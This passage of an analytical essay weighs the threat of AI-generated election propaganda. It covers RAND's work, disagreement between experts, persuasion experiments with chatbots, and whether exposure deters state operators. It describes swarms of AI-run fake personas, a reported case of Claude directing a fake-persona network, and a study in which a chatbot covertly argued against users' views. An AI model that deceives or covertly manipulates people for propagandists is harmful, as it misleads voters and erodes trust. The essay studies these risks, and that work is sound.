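The scenarios also depend on voters who already distrust the system. In Gallup polls cited in the paper, the share of Republicans who were very or somewhat confident in the accuracy of US elections fell from 92 percent in 2006 to 40 percent in 2022, while the share of Democrats rose from 66 to 85 percent. Generative AI cannot explain most of that change, because ChatGPT came out only at the end of the period.

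Posard and colleagues recommended raising public awareness of foreign campaigns, giving local election officials more support, and rehearsing responses to combined threats. They thought exposing influence operations might be the best way to warn the public. They gave an example from 2020, when US intelligence revealed that Iranian operators had posed as the Proud Boys, a far-right group, in threatening emails to Democratic voters.

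Their own first scenario gives a reason for doubt, because hardly anyone notices when a research institution publishes evidence that the Russian posts come from a government campaign. The paper notes that this had happened to RAND in 2020, when its findings about suspicious Twitter accounts received little attention from the news media or social media users. The Iranian case also raises doubt about Helmus's argument about deterrence, because the risk of exposure had not stopped the operators from trying.

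### The policy paper and the change since 2022

The second April paper, Helmus and Chandra's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Threats to Information Integrity and Potential Policy Responses* (2024), reviewed threats and policy proposals. RAND's abstract described its solutions as "tangible and detailed," but Helmus and Chandra wrote in the introduction that they would avoid specific recommendations and summarize the strengths and limits of major proposals. This was a change from 2022, when Helmus had made five recommendations of his own.

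Helmus and Chandra pointed out in the introduction that the United States and other countries had suffered from truth decay before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They expected generative AI to add to this problem by creating new opportunities for deliberate deception and "unwitting misuse" of information. They were concerned about elections and about dangerous groups outside government, which could gain new abilities.

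Helmus's latest known statements on AI propaganda date from 2024. He also discussed AI-generated images and regulation in an undated podcast interview, The Social Chemist's *A New Era in Disinformation*.

Over these two years, his view of where the immediate danger lay changed more than his view of deepfake video. He still thought detection was not keeping up with forgery, and in the 2023 interview he suspected that detectors had fallen further behind since Facebook's competition.

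| | 2022 | 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Main medium | High-quality face-swap video | Text and still images, with video still developing |
| Who can use it | People with skill, time, equipment and footage of the target | Almost anyone who can write a prompt |
| Scale | A few costly fakes, saved for key moments | Large volumes of cheap content, with autonomous campaigns possible later |
| Price of exposure | May deter foreign states from a major deepfake | Same view, though AI text makes foreign origin easier to hide |
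| Detection | Favors the forger | Still favors the forger, perhaps by more |
| Underlying weakness | Truth decay and falling trust in institutions | The same, with particular concern about trust in elections |

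## Where other experts disagree and what the evidence since shows

Helmus thought AI would make propaganda cheaper and harder to trace, and that fear of exposure might keep foreign governments from the most dangerous uses of AI. Some experts are less worried because they doubt many people will see or trust the extra propaganda. Others are more worried because AI may soon be able to imitate whole communities, which earlier propagandists could not afford to do.

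### Lower estimates

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, and Sacha Altay made the fullest case for less concern in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They pointed out that AI falsehoods can sway an election only if people see them and then change their minds. They described attention as "the main bottleneck", since voters already receive more messages than they can take in. Most people who consume misinformation look for it because it suits their views, and plenty was available before AI. Honest campaigns with huge budgets also struggle to persuade voters. A review they cited of 40 field experiments found that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. They also thought realism mattered less than the source, so a poor phone video shared by the BBC would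 have more impact than a polished one from an ordinary user.

Peter Carlyon, a defense and security analyst at RAND Europe, had reached a similar conclusion in RAND's *Deepfakes Aren't the Disinformation Threat They're Made Out to Be* (2023). He used Helmus's Tom Cruise example to argue that ordinary fakery was usually easier, a point that cheaper tools have since weakened. His stronger argument was that people often engage with a fake because they like its message, even when they know it is fake. Millions viewed an AI image of football fans in Madrid waving a giant Palestinian flag, although it looked like a video game. He thought a generated recording that seemed to catch Slovak politicians rigging the 2023 election mattered far less than conventional falsehoods from Russian trolls and local politicians. One monitoring group had flagged 345,000 posts containing election disinformation,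 and he called deepfakes "a drop in the ocean." But that count doesn't measure the posts' influence, and a single well-timed recording could matter more than thousands of unread posts.

### Higher estimates

Researchers at Vanderbilt University's Institute of National Security based their warning on leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company aligned with the government's interests. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* reports that GoLaxy used generative AI to mine social media profiles and create fake personas that adapted their messages to each audience. GoLaxy allegedly used these personas before Taiwan's 2024 election and against opponents of Hong Kong's 2020 national security law. According to the article, it also built profiles of at least 117 members of Congress and more than 2,000 American political figures and thought leaders. Personas that sound local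 could help China engage foreign audiences, which it has historically struggled to do. GoLaxy denied the claims, and Axios could not verify the documents. Even if the documents are genuine, a profile of a politician shows only that the company was interested in that person.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warned about swarms, which they define as groups of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories and pursue shared goals while varying what they post. The agents adapt to people's responses in real time, work across platforms and need little human supervision. They accepted that Russia's 2016 Twitter operation had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and that 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of its content. But they argued that human operators are expensive and slow to change what they do, and that AI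 could remove those limits. A swarm could join a community, win followers and then have many seemingly independent members express the same view. People take cues from what their peers seem to believe, so this false consensus might influence them even if no single post was persuasive.

The swarm argument is a better answer to Simon and Altay than a warning about volume alone would be, because a swarm would try to earn attention and trust before using them. But Schroeder and colleagues described the harms as conditional and said platform design and public skepticism could reduce them.

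### Persuasion in a feed and in a conversation

Early experiments gave little evidence that AI fakes would persuade people better than older forms of disinformation. In 2022 Helmus cited a study by Wittenberg and colleagues, with more than 7,000 participants, in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text. He also cited Barari and colleagues, who found that deepfakes had no advantage over false text or audio. In 2024 he and his co-authors cited the Georgetown and Stanford test, in which propaganda written by GPT-3 was almost as persuasive as real propaganda. Using GPT-3 would therefore save a propagandist money without making the message more convincing.

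Newer models are more persuasive when they can hold a conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere had models argue with British participants about political issues. Conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41 and 52 percent more persuasive, respectively, than fixed messages written by the same models. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

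Argyle (2025), by contrast, reported that neither conversation nor tailoring a message to the reader persuaded people much more than a single generic message. Differences in model and topic may explain the conflicting results. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a review of seven studies in which most of the variation came from the model, the topic and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a one-off message.

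*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest laboratory evidence. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, researched them for about eight hours and earned bonuses for success. AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than these debaters did. In another experiment, it was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

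Debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it lost its advantage and only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Its advantage therefore seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly.

AI has little chance to do that in a social media post. The reader can scroll past in a second, and the post cannot address that reader's particular doubts. In a conversation, the other person has already agreed to pay attention and keeps telling the AI which objections remain.

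Most of these experiments tested political arguments rather than lies. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested falsehoods more directly in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asking 3,996 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. The models could substantially raise or lower belief. However, later corrections reversed the increase, and the models' arguments for a conspiracy had little effect on the mock social media posts participants then wrote. Telling the model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, though a propagandist would have no reason to do this.

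In two survey experiments with 19,145 people, Chen, Kalla and Le found that AI models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, 2026). But participants in these studies have agreed to read or discuss whatever the researchers give them.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

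Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. One likely reason is that the covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up. The result shows that a persuasive model can have little effect when it cannot raise the subject itself. It does not rule out the kind of influence Schroeder and his colleagues fear, because a fake persona on social media can raise a subject.

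Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, took account of this by separating persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. In simplified form:

average effect on the target audience = share who engage × average effect on those who engage

One campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections used chatbots to text voters, and Tadepalli reported that only 1.7 percent replied. If every reply led to a conversation that moved the voter by 10 points, roughly the average in the 2025 British study, the average shift across everyone texted would be 0.17 points.

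Chatbots could still be worth using. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, cited an estimate by Chen and colleagues that chatbots cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving is much smaller than the fall in the cost of writing the messages.

None of these studies directly compares AI fakes with older forms of deception under realistic conditions. To do that, researchers could show people the same false claim in their normal feeds as an AI video, a crude edit or plain text, and measure what they believed weeks later. Deceiving voters near an election would be hard to justify, so the evidence will probably remain indirect.

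### Cheap production and scarce attention

People used AI deceptively in the 2024 elections, but researchers have not shown that it changed who won. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* reports that the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, found no significant evidence that AI had altered results. Still, up to 20,000 people in New Hampshire received robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice and discouraged them from voting.

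A claim that genuine photographs of a crowd welcoming Kamala Harris were fake also went viral, although thousands of people had been there (Atlantic Council, 2024).

The lack of evidence that AI affected election results is only partly reassuring, because researchers have had limited data. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* describes how one team built an archive of AI use in campaigns with help from an association of political consultants. The team wanted to include local races, where AI might have more effect and journalists were less likely to notice it.

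Campaigns used AI much more by the 2026 midterms. According to Tadepalli, they spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90 percent of it by Republicans. Republicans lost heavily, and polls in key races had underestimated Democrats by about four points. Tadepalli argued that effective AI advertising should have produced a late swing toward Republicans. But Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements, and polls can be wrong for many reasons. Party advertising is also weak evidence about covert foreign propaganda. The low response to chatbot texts is better evidence because it directly measures how hard it is to get voters' attention.

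Foreign operators have had the same difficulty. OpenAI's first report on covert operations that used its models covered five. Tadepalli noted that none scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Many operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Paternoster and Schumann (2026) reported for Euronews in February on doctored videos of Hollywood actors urging European leaders to push Ukraine into a peace deal on Russia's terms. Accounts with generic names and no followers were sharing the videos.

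Other AI fakes have reached large audiences. In May 2026, a Facebook page called "Soldier's Truth" posted an AI-generated video that got more than 915,000 views, according to Euromaidan Press (2026). It showed an invented Ukrainian soldier who had not been home for two years and asked whether his sacrifice was necessary. Maitland and Lee (2025) reported for NewsGuard that false claims from the Russian campaign Storm-1516 often reach millions of views. Views do not show that people believed the claims, and some may come from automated accounts, but these cases show that propagandists can sometimes get attention. The soldier video probably benefited from real exhaustion with the war, which fits Simon and Altay's point about demand, but AI let the propagandist meet that demand with an invented soldier.

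Helmus's 2023 forecast of autonomous campaigns has partly come true. In 2025 Anthropic reported that someone had used its model Claude to direct a network of fake personas and decide when they should comment, like or share. People still set the goals, so the campaign was not fully autonomous, but it automated decisions that Helmus had thought still required human operators.

There is little experimental evidence on whether such personas could win people's trust over months. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) thought that AI probably did not yet outperform professionals outside the laboratory, but stressed how hard this was to know. Linch defines persuasion to include building relationships and capturing attention, but the typical conversation in the debater study lasted 14 minutes, too short to test either ability properly.

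Social media companies have the data that would help most. They could check whether an operation's accounts gained more real followers after it adopted AI, and whether those followers began repeating its claims. If the number of posts rose but real engagement did not, Simon and Altay's view would look stronger. Evidence that fake personas had become trusted members of online groups would support Schroeder and his colleagues.

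### Exposure as a deterrent

Three later cases give limited support to Helmus's view that the risk of getting caught might deter foreign governments.

In 2024 someone used a deepfake of Dmytro Kuleba, Ukraine's former foreign minister, to seek sensitive information about Ukrainian weapons from US Senator Ben Cardin. People briefed on the FBI's investigation suggested that the Russian government could be responsible, according to The Cipher Brief's *Lawmakers ‘Bullseye and Bait’ in AI-Driven Deepfake Campaigns* (2025). Their suggestion is much weaker than a formal accusation, and no known penalty followed.

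The next year, someone used fake audio of US Secretary of State Marco Rubio to target senior officials, including three foreign ministers. A State Department cable about the recordings also mentioned a Russia-linked actor who had posed as a department official, but The Cipher Brief described that as a separate investigation. The Cipher Brief did not identify who was behind the Rubio audio, and without a known culprit, nobody could be punished.

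Impersonation is a security threat even if AI has little effect on mass opinion. The arguments about scarce attention barely apply to it, because a caller who seems to be a foreign minister already has the target's attention and needs to deceive only one person.

The third case, from August 2026, involved deepfakes in which two Ukrainian lawmakers seemed to call for surrender and peace talks. Pro-Kremlin Telegram channels spread the videos, which got about 130,000 views in two weeks, according to NewsGuard research summarized in gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026). The channels' loyalties were clear, but they did not show who had made the videos. As with the Zelensky deepfake in 2022, a firm attribution would probably have done Russia little harm.

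Public identification has not stopped some operators. Researchers had repeatedly exposed Storm-1516, yet Maitland and Lee described it in December 2025 as the most prolific and rapidly expanding of Russia's influence operations. At the end of 2024, the US Treasury sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise (CGE), a Moscow organization, over AI-assisted disinformation about that year's US election. CGE employees received a government award the following year, according to Gnida Project's *Disinformation update*. Exposure may have helped the operators' standing at home more than the sanctions discouraged them.

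Russian forces also seem willing to use fakes that others can soon check. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (November 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that military units were using deepfakes to fake the capture of towns they did not control. Schroeder and colleagues suggested that some propagandists may even welcome exposure, because news of the manipulation can also spread confusion.

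The United States has become less able to expose foreign influence campaigns. Axios reported that the FBI, the State Department and the cybersecurity agency CISA had all cut offices that shared information about these campaigns with private companies. Helmus suggested warning adversaries in advance, but such warnings are less credible if fewer people are looking for the culprits.

These cases do not fully refute him, because none involved a spectacular fake that might have decided an election. The 2024 US election passed without the last-minute deepfake of a president that he had described. Fear of retaliation or the appeal of cruder methods might explain this.

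The best evidence for deterrence would be records showing that officials planned a major deepfake and dropped it because they feared the response. A government with more to lose than Russia would also be a fairer test. GoLaxy's denial suggests that the company, at least, thought being linked to such work could hurt it.
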